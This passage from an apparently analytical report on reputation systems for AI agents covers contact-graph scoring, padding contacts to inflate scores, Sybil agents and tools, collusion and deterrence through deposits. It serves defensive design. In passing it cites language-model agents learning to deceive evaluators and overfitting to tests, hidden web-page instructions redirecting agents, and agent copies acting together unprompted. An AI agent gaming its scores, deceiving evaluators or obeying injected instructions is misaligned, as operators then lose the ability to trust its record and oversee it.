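How much work this takes depends on how fast evidence fades. If evidence has a half-life of h days and an agent gets r ratings a day, its evidence settles at around r × h / ln 2 ratings. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, a confidence of 0.2 required evidence worth 1.25 ratings. With a half-life of three days, that means about two ratings a week for each agent. For the 135 flagged agents, the operator would need about 39 checked jobs a day, or 2% of the jobs at a service that handles 2,000 a day. With a half-life of 30 days, she would need about four a day.

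Choosing agents in proportion to their scores also keeps evidence coming in, but it can give more work to low-scored agents. If half the agents score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the low-scored half still gets 10% of the work.

The risk is that some of the reserved jobs will fail. Suppose unreliable agents fail on half of their jobs and reliable ones on 5%. If the 39 daily jobs are spread evenly over the flagged agents, about seven will fail, compared with two if they had all gone to reliable agents. Five extra failures a day may be acceptable when a failure means repeating a unit conversion, but not if each one could corrupt the database.

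The operator should therefore use jobs with known answers, or check the results before anyone relies on them. The agents should work on an isolated copy of the database, without real credentials or private data, because checking an answer doesn't reveal whether the agent leaked something while producing it. She should not give real work to an agent she has good reason to think is malicious. The drawback of these precautions is that success on simple, isolated jobs is weak evidence about difficult or sensitive ones.

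### Newcomers and overloaded favourites

New agents also need a share of the reserved work. Cairn doesn't recommend them because they fall below its minimum confidence. Similarly, Ramji and colleagues' method can't rate a new provider until a buyer with suitable connections has used that provider. If everyone followed such recommendations, newcomers would never get the work they need to earn a rating.

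A new agent may need more test jobs than the operator expects. If it succeeds on four out of four jobs, its true success rate could easily be as low as 50%. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%, the operator needs to see 29 successes in a row. To be equally confident that it is above 95%, she needs 59. She could let a new agent do low-stakes work after a few successes and raise its limits as its record grows.

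The agents with the best scores can have the opposite problem of getting too many requests. Yu, Miao and colleagues, in *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, explain that trust models tend to send most requests to a few highly rated agents. If those agents have limited capacity, the resulting delays damage their reputations. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) found this pattern in a simulation. As the agents' scores rose, they received too many requests and missed deadlines. Their scores then fell and later rose again, even though the agents stayed honest throughout.

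*Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity* (Konorski) notes that the damage can occur when all clients share one pool of capacity rather than each having a reserved share. Operators can run extra copies of many AI agents, so the agents may be less vulnerable than the tools they use. For example, a volunteer-run unit converter could easily become overloaded if every agent switched to it because it had the best score.

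Yu and colleagues address this by helping each agent decide which requests to accept, and in their simulation this came close to the most efficient use of the agents' combined capacity. The operator could also spread work among all the agents above her threshold instead of always choosing the top one. She should score lateness separately from accuracy, as Cairn lets raters do, so that a converter with a long queue doesn't look like one that gives wrong answers.

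## Agents that choose contacts to raise their scores

All the scoring methods so far assume that agents choose their tools and sources for the sake of the work. Once agents, or the people who run them, know that contacts affect scores, some will start padding, which means contacting reputable resources just to raise their scores.

### The effect of one extra call

In the earlier example with three agents, C used an unknown resource, R3, and a malicious one, R4, and plain averaging gave it a score of 0.167. Suppose C now calls R1, which the database's operator knows is reliable, and ignores the answer. C's score rises to 0.545. Because R3 now has a higher-scoring user, its score rises from 0.333 to 0.636, which raises B's from 0.5 to 0.727 even though B has done nothing. C, R3 and B all score higher, but none of them has become more reliable. If the operator weights links by the raw number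 of calls, C can get its score as close to 1 as it likes by repeating the call.

Other rules give different results. The last column of this table shows the opposite case, in which agent A has a good score and calls R4 once by accident.

| Scoring rule | C, before and after calling R1 | A, before and after calling R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.167 → 0.545 | 0.833 → 0.455 |
| Belief propagation, 80% agreement | 0.226 → 0.539 | 0.774 → 0.461 |
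| Belief propagation, rates from the invented log of 1,000 contacts | 0.011 → 0.012 | 0.109 → 0.012 |
| Score of the agent's worst resource | 0 → 0 | 0.667 → 0 |

Belief propagation with a single agreement rate is about as easy to manipulate as averaging, and a call to a second reliable resource would bring C's score to 0.82. In the version based on the invented log, that call barely changes the score because a good contact counts as very weak evidence. Even in that version, about 24 good contacts would cancel out the effect of R4, and C might be able to make them in a few seconds.

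Under the minimum rule, C can't improve its score by adding contacts. But the rule treats A's accidental use of a malicious resource the same as C's habitual use. If each resource has a 1% chance of being malicious, an honest agent that uses 70 of them has slightly more than a 50% chance of scoring 0.

### Why a contact stops being informative

Suppose that 80% of reliable agents use R1 and 20% of unreliable ones do. If an agent had an even chance of being reliable, learning that it uses R1 raises that chance to 0.8. Here is what happens as more of the unreliable agents copy the reliable ones:

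| Unreliable agents that use R1 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a user of R1 is reliable | 80% | 67% | 57% | 50% | 44% |

Once 80% of unreliable agents use R1, the same share as reliable agents, the contact is worthless as evidence. Above that share, it counts slightly against an agent, because a fifth of the reliable agents don't use R1. If every agent uses R1, the chance that an agent with this contact is reliable returns to 50%. An operator who still relies on the old figures will keep treating each contact as showing an 80% chance that the agent is reliable.

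In economics, a signal is an action that reveals something about whoever takes it. Under Mittal's second theorem, a signal keeps working if reliable agents find it worthwhile and unreliable ones don't. Just raising R1's price doesn't achieve this. A one-euro fee per call would deter an honest newcomer as much as a fraudster, and perhaps more, since the fraudster may expect to earn more from being admitted. The contact has to be a greater burden for unreliable agents than for reliable ones.

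### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. In its opening example, children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In this two-player game, Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates. Contestant sees the rule and can change a candidate's features, for a points penalty that both players know. Jury wants to classify candidates correctly by their original features. Contestant gets +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so it will make a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance only if the penalty is less than 2 points.

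The operator's best response is often a stricter threshold. Suppose that agents using at least five reputable resources are reliable, and that each added contact lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5. An agent will add up to three contacts, so the operator should require eight resources. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which raising the threshold from 50 to 52 makes the classification perfect again.

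The stricter threshold has two drawbacks for a contact graph. A reliable agent that needs only five resources now has to add unnecessary contacts too. The threshold also has to be absurdly high when adding contacts barely lowers an agent's payoff. If each contact lowers it by 0.01, an agent will add up to 199, so the operator would have to require 204. If contacts don't lower the payoff at all, no threshold works.

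Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best rule when costs are separable, which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost, however the candidate arrived at it. They also proved that, for costs in general, closely approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum is hard.

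They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. A spammer can easily change the number of words in a review, but removing the link to the advertised site defeats the review's purpose. The researchers rated how hard such features are to change and let simulated spammers respond to the published rule. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and when the difficulty ratings were partly wrong. Real spammers, though, may find tricks that the simulation leaves out.

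If C commits fraud through R4, then R4 is like the link in a spam review. C would lose a lot by dropping it, while adding R1 takes almost no effort. This is another reason to give bad contacts more weight than good ones. The argument depends on a complete log, though, because C could hide its use of R4 inside a script.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Some agents that respond to a score do get better. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by what the response causes. A candidate's response to the rule is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the quality the rule is supposed to predict, and improvement if it also raises that quality.

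Their example is a company that favours software engineers who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. The company gets better applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely tend to contribute, it gets more contributions from the same engineers. The correlation in the company's data could be identical in both cases.

An agent that switches to a better unit converter may improve, but one that calls the better converter once and then keeps using the old one raises its score without improving.

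Miller and colleagues measure the improvement a rule causes as the average quality after everyone has responded to it, minus the average before. A rule can cause improvement even if it rewards something that doesn't affect quality, as long as the easiest way to earn the reward also improves quality. An entry test for an archive might work like this if studying the material is easier than cheating. They also prove that designing rules that cause improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause quality.

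The operator could run an experiment in which she tells a random half of the agents' owners that using a certain converter raises scores, then compares the two groups' checked results. Suppose the informed agents' average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and their success rate from 70% to 73%, while nothing changes for the others. By Miller and colleagues' definition, this rule encourages improvement because average quality rose. But the scores rose by 20 points and the success rate by only three, so the scores are now much too high. She needs to look at the changes in both scores and success rate.

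Researchers have also tried to learn causes without a deliberate experiment. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) mentions work that does this using changes in the published rule, but the methods it describes apply only to predicting quantities, not to sorting candidates into classes.

### When nobody is trying to cheat

Scores can also become uninformative when no one is trying to game them. Suppose the developer of a popular agent framework sees that one converter has the best rating and makes it the default. Soon nearly every agent, reliable or not, uses it. The unreliable agents' conversions may well improve, which is good for their users, but using that converter no longer helps to distinguish them from reliable agents. Meanwhile, a new and better converter gets no calls and therefore no rating.

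*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, provides a general framework for predictions that change what they predict. A common response is to retrain the model on the new data, publish it again and repeat. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes behaviour changes smoothly with the model, whereas strategic classification starts from what each agent stands to gain.

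If every agent uses R1, an operator who retrains will give the contact no weight. If calling R1 has no downside, agents have no reason to stop, so the arrangement can stay stable indefinitely even though the contact reveals nothing. If calling R1 has a small downside, the behavior could cycle. Agents stop padding because it no longer raises their scores, which makes the contact informative again. The operator then restores its weight, and agents resume padding.

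Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own predictions, since a platform shows people the videos it expects them to watch. In the simplest version, retraining gives

new score = (α × quality + β × old score) / (1 + δ)

where α is the strength of the stable part, β is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty on large scores that the operator can choose. The scores settle at α × quality / (1 + δ − β), whatever their starting values, as long as β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

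Take two converters that the operator scores by how much agents use them, with α = 0.3, β = 0.6 and δ = 0:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New converter, quality 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.390 | 0.504 | 0.572 | 0.675 |
| Old converter, quality 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 0.467 | 0.375 |

The better converter takes the lead in the third round despite a very poor start. The ratio of two successive changes is enough to estimate the feedback: 0.114/0.190 = 0.6. If β were 1.5, the old converter's lead would grow instead. Setting δ to 1 would prevent this, and the scores would settle at 0.54 and 0.30.

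This is encouraging, but the proof requires that every item keeps appearing in the data. If all agents follow the ratings and none tries the new converter, there will be no data on it for retraining. The operator could reserve a few test jobs for new tools, as she does for agents with low scores. The stable part may also be something other than quality. If many frameworks list the old converter first for historical reasons, retraining on usage will preserve that advantage too, so it is much better to retrain on checked outcomes.

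### FRAUDAR and purchased links

Fraudsters on social networks and review sites have padded their contacts for years, a practice researchers call camouflage. *Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports camouflage in about 20% of financial fraud cases.

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) studies businesses that buy fake followers or reviews. The seller controls many accounts and links them to its customers, which creates an unusually dense block in the graph of accounts and the businesses they follow or review. To look normal, the accounts also follow celebrities or review popular products. Some accounts are hijacked from honest people, so they already have a history of real activity. The paper assumes that the fraudsters know the whole graph and how the detector works.

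FRAUDAR gives each link a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of users linked to the product or account. A group's score is the total weight of the links inside it divided by its number of nodes. The algorithm starts with the entire graph, repeatedly removes the node that contributes least, and returns the group that had the highest score along the way. That score is at least half the highest possible score.

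Camouflage doesn't help, because links to celebrities fall outside the fraudulent group and leave the weights inside it unchanged. Hooi and colleagues point out that this protection would fail if a link's weight depended on how many links the user has. A fraudster could then add harmless links to shrink the weight of the fraudulent ones. Plain averaging has this flaw. When C called R1, R4's share of C's score fell from a half to a third.

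The method also limits how much fraud can go unnoticed. If m accounts promote n customers, and at least a fraction λ of each customer's links are fake, the number of fake links can't exceed

2 × (m + n) × (score of the group FRAUDAR found) × log(m/λ + 5)

without FRAUDAR detecting them. On data from TripAdvisor, with λ = 0.5, 50 fake accounts promoting 100 products would have to stay below 2% of the possible links. That is fewer than 100 links, or about two per account.

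The researchers then planted 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products among 2,000 users and 2,000 products from Amazon. The four test cases were no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, and hijacked accounts. When fake users had links to at least 4% of the fraudulent products, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 in all four cases. An earlier method, SPOKEN, reached 0.9 only when there was no camouflage and that share was above 6%.

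On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that together had made 68% of the possible follows to 4,313 others. The researchers sampled 125 accounts from each side and judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The figure was 25% for undetected accounts with similar numbers of followers. People delete accounts for many reasons, so these figures probably overstate the fraud, but both detected groups were substantially above the comparison group.

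FRAUDAR would be useful against someone who uses many agents to promote a tool. It wouldn't catch C, because one agent calling one reputable resource doesn't form a dense group. It could also raise false alarms, because a thousand honest copies of an agent with the same ten tools form a group of the highest possible density. Such groups also raise the limit on how much fraud can go unnoticed, which is another reason to merge copies first.

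Later work found weaknesses in this kind of defence. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that fraudsters can weaken FRAUDAR by making their accounts act less alike. In *CAMERA* (2026), methods that try to remove camouflage links did well on Reddit data but poorly on other datasets, such as one from Instagram.

### Reputable news in misleading stories

Unreliable agents may also use good sources to make their output more convincing. People do this with news. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives*, studied links that a panel of over 1.6 million American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They identified mainstream articles that people who shared fake news also tended to share, and compared them with other articles from the same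 outlets.

A program extracted simple claims about who did what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people". The researchers called a claim potentially misleading if it recurred in fake news or appeared in statements that fact-checkers had rated false. Articles shared alongside fake news averaged 0.94 such claims, compared with 0.58 for the others. Their odds of containing at least one were about 1.24 times as high, after adjusting for the political leanings of each article's audience.

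One case was an accurate *Washington Post* headline that vaccinated people made up a majority of covid deaths. Most Americans had been vaccinated by then, so each vaccinated person could still have had a much lower risk of dying, but the headline suited people who wanted to argue that vaccines don't work. In 2020, others shared a 2012 *New York Times* article about faulty postal ballots, and some stressed the newspaper's name to support their case.

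The effect is modest, and the researchers inferred people's purposes from patterns of sharing. Of nine vaccine articles they examined closely, four had no obvious misleading use. A smaller British study, *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020), found something similar when it looked at junk news itself. Nearly all of the 22 popular stories it examined put a slant on reporting by more established outlets.

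Both studies are about people, but an AI agent can just as easily cite a real PubMed paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support. To catch this, the operator has to compare the agent's claims with the source.

### Tests on language-model agents

We know of no test in which language-model agents had information about how their contacts affected their scores and could change those contacts in response, though a more thorough search might find one. For now, the claim that agents will pad their contacts to raise their scores rests on theory and on how people behave.

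Chishti and colleagues cite related work by Niu and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents learned to deceive their evaluators. They also warn that agents can overfit to known tests, passing them without being competent at the underlying task.

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow against simulated attacks, which followed a fixed script. In one, two malicious finance agents called each other and made 82 calls to five well-connected agents, but the quality of search results didn't change. In the most damaging attack, two medical agents did much the same within their own field, and precision fell by four percentage points.

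These results don't apply to padding. In TrustFlow, reputation flows from the caller to the agent it calls, so calling a respected agent can't directly raise the caller's score. TrustFlow also divides each caller's influence among all its calls, which weakens an attacker that makes many calls. In a contact graph that scores agents by averaging their resources, the same division helps the attacker.

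### What each defence costs

Giving popular resources less weight is only a partial defence. Suppose 100 of 200 agents use R1, while 25 use R3 and 25 use R4. The weighting log₂(N/n), where N is the number of agents and n is the number using the resource, gives R1 a weight of 1 and the others 3 each. If R3's score stays at 0.333, calling R1 raises C's score from 0.167 to 0.286, compared with 0.444 under equal weights. But C can still reach 0.444 by finding a reliable resource with only 25 users. The weighting also gives honest agents less credit for using popular tools, which sensible people often choose because they work.

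Counting only contacts with checked outcomes is much stronger. C's call would count only if R1's answer contributed to a job that somebody had checked and found correct, so C would have to do some good work to improve its score. But this removes most of the reason for using contacts, which is to judge agents whose work nobody has checked.

Random audits are a cheaper compromise. The operator checks a share a of contacts to see whether the agent really used the result. If padding gains an agent g when it goes unnoticed and costs it L when an audit exposes it, padding stops paying once

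a > g / (g + L)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, auditing just over 10% of contacts is enough to deter agents from choosing contacts to raise their scores. However, the penalty has little effect on an agent that can easily return under a new name.

Access to a resource that screens its users can remain evidence of reliability even when every agent wants it. Suppose a restricted archive admits 60% of the reliable agents that apply and 5% of the unreliable ones. If every agent applies and half are reliable, an agent with access has a 92% chance of being reliable. But the operator is relying on the archive's judgement. If the archive admits only agents from universities, access mostly indicates university affiliation, and good agents from elsewhere get no credit. If the archive bases admission on the operator's own scores, access adds no new evidence.

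Another option is to cap the total credit from good contacts but not the penalty for bad ones. With 80% agreement, four reliable resources raise an unknown agent's score from 0.5 to 0.996. If good contacts can at most double the odds, the score can't rise above 0.667, however many the agent adds. C would get 0.333 after calling R1, instead of 0.539. The drawback is that a good newcomer can't earn a high score through contacts alone. That seems acceptable, because an operator who needs a score of 0.9 for risky work should want to see some checked results too. She could exempt contacts with well-screened resources from the cap.

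She might also keep the scoring rule secret. Hardt and colleagues argue that this isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Someone with 20 nearly identical agents could give each one a different extra contact and see whose score goes up. Secrecy also makes appeals harder and stops honest owners from learning that their converter is bad.

It makes more sense to publish the rule but not which jobs will be audited. If the operator picks those jobs at random after the work is done, the selection can't leak beforehand. For test jobs, Chishti and colleagues recommend generating new tasks so that agents can't prepare for a fixed set.

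## Agents that exploit or abandon a good record

An agent can also earn a good score honestly and then use it to get a job that is worth cheating on. The impostor behind postmark-mcp did the same with a tool, building trust in it before adding malicious code. The camouflage agents in Cairn's simulation followed a fixed script when they turned bad, so the simulation tested how well scores expose such agents, not whether the prospect of a bad score deters them.

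### When honesty pays

Suppose a good record is worth 10 per period to an agent's owner, and a new identity is worth 6. If the agent cheats, the owner gains a one-time amount G, drops the old identity and carries on under a new one. The owner then gets 4 less in each period, starting with the next one.

How much that matters now depends on the discount factor d, which is the value of a payment next period relative to the same payment today. It also reflects the chance that the agent will still be in business. The future losses add up to 4 × (d + d² + d³ + …), so honesty pays if

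G ≤ d/(1 − d) × (value of a good record − value of a new identity)

With d = 0.9, the limit is 9 × 4 = 36. Any larger gain is tempting. The limit falls quickly if the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Largest gain that doesn't tempt |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| The new identity is worth 10 again after five periods | 14.7 |
| Clients notice cheating only a quarter of the time | 9 |
| d is 0.5, because the owner may soon shut the agent down | 4 |

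A score based on the tools and sources an agent uses is a weak deterrent even when it is accurate, because a new agent can repeat the old one's tool calls in an afternoon and earn a similar score. A record of checked jobs may take months to build.

### The conflict with helping newcomers

Most remedies for the cold start problem make a new identity more valuable. If newcomers inherit a score from their tools, and this makes a new identity worth 9 per period, an owner who cheats loses only 1 per period. The limit then drops from 36 to 9.

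The condition itself creates this conflict. With d = 0.9, a permanent income of 10 per period is worth 100 today and an income of 6 is worth 60, so an honest newcomer starts 40 behind an established agent. The limit of 36 is that same 40 discounted by one period (0.9 × 40). Anything that narrows the gap for honest newcomers also narrows it, by the same amount, for cheats who come back under a new name, unless the database's operator can tell them apart.

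In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved a version of this for a whole community. In their model, random pairs of players choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A fraction α of the players leaves each period, newcomers replace them, and anyone can take a new identity for free.

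If identities were permanent, players could sustain almost full cooperation by punishing anyone who had just misbehaved. If players can change identities freely, one can defect and return as a newcomer. Everyone could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single defection, but then one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

Putting newcomers at a disadvantage works. They cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. An established player who breaks the rules has to start again as a newcomer. If a fraction α of players leaves each period, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 for full cooperation. The community therefore loses about 5% of the benefits of cooperation at 10% turnover, and 11% at 20% turnover. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and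 mistakes are rare but unavoidable.

Everyone in this model is equally competent, so newcomers are at a disadvantage only because they might be cheats who have returned under new identities. With AI agents, the operator also has the problem that an honest newcomer may be bad at the job.

### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

The honesty condition treats the gain from cheating as fixed, but a better record usually brings bigger jobs. *Tempting the Agent* models an agent for which both sides of the condition grow together. The agent's record has a level (how well clients rate it) and a maturity (how much evidence supports the rating). Both run from 0 to 1 and determine how much business clients entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, the amount is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth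 of the maximum.

In each period, the agent has two options:

- It can stay honest, earn a fee f on each unit of business, and decide how much effort to put into quality, which affects its future rating.
- It can cheat, take a share θ of the business it is handling, pay a fixed cost and start again with a poor record.

More reputation always makes the agent's position more valuable, but it doesn't always make the agent more trustworthy. When records change slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

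θ > f / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the present value of the fees the agent would earn on one unit of business by staying honest for good. In the paper's baseline, the fee is 6% and an agent that cheats can take 70%. With d = 0.9, the honest fees are worth 60%, so each extra unit of business adds more to the gain from cheating than to the value of honesty. With d = 0.95, they are worth 120%, so a good reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

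With the other baseline values in the paper's formula, cheating is profitable at d = 0.9 once the agent handles more than about 45% of the maximum business, but it is never profitable at d = 0.95. The operator could therefore see two agents with identical excellent records, one safe and the other about to steal from her because its owner cares less about the future.

The paper also finds that cheating is more attractive if the agent would keep part of its old record than if it would have to start from nothing. In the numerical solutions, a forced restart generally left fewer situations in which the agent gained by cheating. This is a good argument against averaging serious fraud into a success rate, because an agent that steals on one job out of 500 still has a success rate of 99.8%. The operator should cancel the agent's record instead.

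In the model, even agents that never cheat put in less effort as their rating rises, because they have less left to gain. They put in more effort as their record matures.

These results come from theory and numerical solutions for a single agent, with no market data. The model's clients respond mechanically to the record and never consider that a highly rated agent has more to steal. A real client could limit the size of each job.

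### Fake agents and tools made by the agent's owner

An owner can replace one identity with another, or use many at once, which are called Sybil identities. An owner who does the latter in a contact graph can create the tools as well as the agents.

Suppose agent C uses only the malicious resource R4, so plain averaging gives C a score of 0. C's owner creates nine new agents and one new tool. Each new agent calls the tool and the reliable resource R1, and C starts using the tool too. The tool's score settles at 0.9 and C's at 0.45. If the owner makes nine such tools, C's score rises to 0.81.

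This is harder to catch than padding. C never calls R1, and it may really use the new tools, which could be ordinary converters under new names. Random audits of whether C used the results it got from them would find nothing wrong. The owner also controls the tools' logs and could add entries for calls that never happened.

The operator can solve most of this problem if she knows who owns each agent and tool. If she ignores every contact between an agent and a tool with the same owner, C's score returns to 0. If she merges the owner's ten agents into one node but keeps those contacts, the node gets 0.5 however many tools the owner creates, because it has one real contact with a good resource and one with a bad one. If she doesn't know who owns what, she has to look for circumstantial signs, such as accounts funded from the same source or a group of agents and tools that almost nobody else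 uses.

### What no symmetric score can prevent

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can fully resist Sybil identities. Jonathan Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the nodes leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore depend only on the pattern of links.

Such a function is vulnerable because an attacker can build a complete copy of the network out of fake agents and fake tools. The copy has the same pattern of links as the original, so the fake version of the best agent must get the same score as the real one. HITS and PageRank without seeds are both symmetric. Copying a large network convincingly might be a lot of work, which the theorem doesn't account for, but the operator shouldn't rely on that because software can create agents and tools automatically.

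Seeds break the symmetry because a copy of a seed such as R1 is not itself a seed. In TrustRank, a copied set of pages gets no score until a page that already has some trust links to it, which a spammer can't easily arrange. A contact graph lacks this protection because agents create their own links, so any fake agent can connect itself to R1 by calling it. Seeds help only where the trusted side has to agree to the link, as when a restricted archive admits an agent or an audited agent chooses a tool.

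The operator can also limit how much trust flows from the seeds along each link. If each link can carry at most one unit, and three links connect an attacker's group to the rest of the graph, the whole group can receive at most three units, whether it contains ten identities or 10,000. The operator has to calculate the flow to all the identities together, because if she calculates it separately for each one, every fake agent could get the full three units.

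Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric scores based on paths or flows are Sybil-proof. In a contact graph, however, this limit again gives little protection if the attacker can add links by calling more public tools. The limit also holds back honest newcomers, who have few links.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. The worst-case damage per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions and doesn't depend on how many users there are. This is a strong guarantee, but because the limit is per user, it is most helpful when an attacker can't pose as many users.

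Making registration harder could help with that. Traupman mentions systems that require users to complete a computation or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, before opening an account. A CAPTCHA makes little sense for AI agents, since it is meant to block all software, including honest agents.

### Ratings in return for ratings

Independent parties can also collude by doing each other favours. *Reciprocity-induced bias in digital reputation* (Livan, Caccioli and Aste, 2016) looked for signs of this on the technology site Slashdot, the review site Epinions, and Wikipedia. Slashdot users label each other "friend" or "foe", and for Wikipedia the study treated edits as positive or negative ratings. It included only users who had given and received at least ten ratings within the group studied.

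To find out how many mutual ratings would occur by chance, they randomly redirected ratings without changing how many positive and negative ratings each user gave and received. They also searched for the highest possible share of mutual ratings under the same restriction.

| Share of positive ratings that were mutual | Slashdot | Epinions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 41.3% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
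| Expected by chance | 2.3–2.5% | 2.3–2.5% | 3.0–3.3% |
| Highest possible | about 47% | about 48% | about 37% |

Mutual negative ratings were also more common than expected by chance, which could reflect retaliation. On all three sites, a mutual positive rating added more to reputation on average than a one-sided one. The difference was largest on Epinions, at about 40%.

The excess is very large, but it doesn't prove collusion. People who like each other's comments or share tastes will often rate each other well without agreeing to, and random redirection removes the effect of these honest reasons as well as that of collusion. A "friend" label on Slashdot also isn't quite a judgement of quality.

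Livan and colleagues found that removing a small share of mutual positive ratings made the average contributions of mutual and one-sided ratings statistically indistinguishable. When they picked pairs of users at random, they had to remove 3% on Slashdot, about 8% on Epinions and about 11% on Wikipedia. This corrects a site-wide average, but it doesn't show that any particular user's score became more accurate.

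Tools don't rate agents, so a contact graph has no exact equivalent. The closest is an arrangement between two owners to have their agents use each other's tools. The operator could test for this in much the same way, by shuffling the contacts while keeping each agent's and each tool's total number of contacts fixed, then checking which pairs of owners use each other's tools far more than expected by chance. She should treat these pairs as leads to investigate, because the two companies may simply be business partners.

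### Whether deterrence works on AI agents

The honesty condition assumes that whoever decides to cheat thinks ahead and also bears the loss. This assumption fits well when an owner instructs an agent to steal, but it doesn't fit other failures.

An agent may start doing harm because its owner replaced the model overnight, or because a web page contained hidden instructions. In these cases, nobody weighed the gain from doing harm against the future value of the record, so the record offers no protection. The language model may also have no stake in the record, because its owner is the one who loses business, and the copy that did the damage may finish running a few minutes later.

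Penalties can still be useful in such cases because they give the owner a reason to test new models and supervise agents. However, they deter carelessness by the owner rather than bad behaviour by the agent, and they work only if the owner can prevent the failure. An owner who can't predict what a new model will do may incur the penalty despite wanting to avoid it.

Copies that share the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) probably share the same flaws, so a thousand good records can become unreliable on the same day. Separate records also let a dishonest owner with 100 identities try a fraud on one and see whether anyone notices before using the others. If the fraud is detected, the owner loses one record, worth 36 in the earlier example. The loss would be 3,600 if all the owner's agents had to start again after one detected fraud.

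Copies of an agent might even act together without instructions from their owner. An operator who assumes that each copy acts independently and is deterred by its own record could then badly underestimate the risk.

### Deposits

A deposit that the owner forfeits for cheating raises the honesty limit by its full amount if someone detects the cheating. If newcomers inherit a value of 9 and the limit has fallen to 9, a deposit of 27 restores the limit to 36. An honest newcomer eventually gets the money back, so deposits ease the conflict between welcoming newcomers and deterring cheats.

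Deposits require someone to decide when an owner has forfeited the money, so Friedman and Resnick see an advantage in plain entry fees, which need no judge. But the right fee is hard to set when owners differ in wealth. A fee large enough to deter a rich company may exclude a hobbyist, and even the best compromise can keep out some honest people without stopping the richest cheats. Deposits can also exclude owners who can't easily raise the money.

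In *Tempting the Agent*, a fairly small deposit can make cheating unprofitable at every level of reputation. The formula implies that about 8% of the business handled is enough, given the baseline values, d = 0.9, and the assumption that tying up the money costs the owner 3% of the deposit per period. This result also assumes that records hardly change and that a cheat always loses the deposit.

A larger deposit also makes honest work less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond by putting in less effort. If tying up the money costs more than 1 − d of the deposit per period, a larger deposit can increase a busy agent's temptation to cheat, though in the simplified version of the model it never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before. The operator should therefore set the deposit no higher than she needs, and could pay interest on it.

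### Records that follow the owner

If a new agent inherits its owner's bad record, the owner gains much less by starting again. Suppose this reduces the value of a new identity from 6 to 2 for an owner with a history of fraud. The limit then rises from 36 to 72, with no extra burden on honest newcomers. Inheriting the record addresses the cause of the conflict because it separates returning cheats from genuine newcomers.

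Wu and Konstantinidis's RepuLink penalises those who endorse a bad participant. When a participant leaves, RepuLink deactivates its identity but keeps its history, so that the participant can't escape its past by rejoining. This works only if someone can connect the new identity to the old one, and the paper doesn't explain how to do that when an owner hides the connection.

Friedman and Resnick propose a way to make the connection without revealing who anyone is. A trusted intermediary issues each person one certificate per community. The applicant creates a new pseudonym, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the intermediary with proof of their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has never had a certificate for that community, then signs the disguised pseudonym. The applicant removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. Everyone can see that the pseudonym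 is its holder's only one, but the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym it signed. The applicant should wait before using the pseudonym, since one that appears minutes after a request is easy to trace.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, who might run thousands of agents under it. Deciding what counts as one owner is the hard part, because a company can set up subsidiaries. A shared record can also unfairly count against a large company's good agents if another team there deploys a bad one.

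ERC-8004's identity tokens are transferable, so someone could buy a good record to exploit it. But Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately gives departing owners a reason to stay honest. The operator could allow sales but require the buyer to earn most of the score again.

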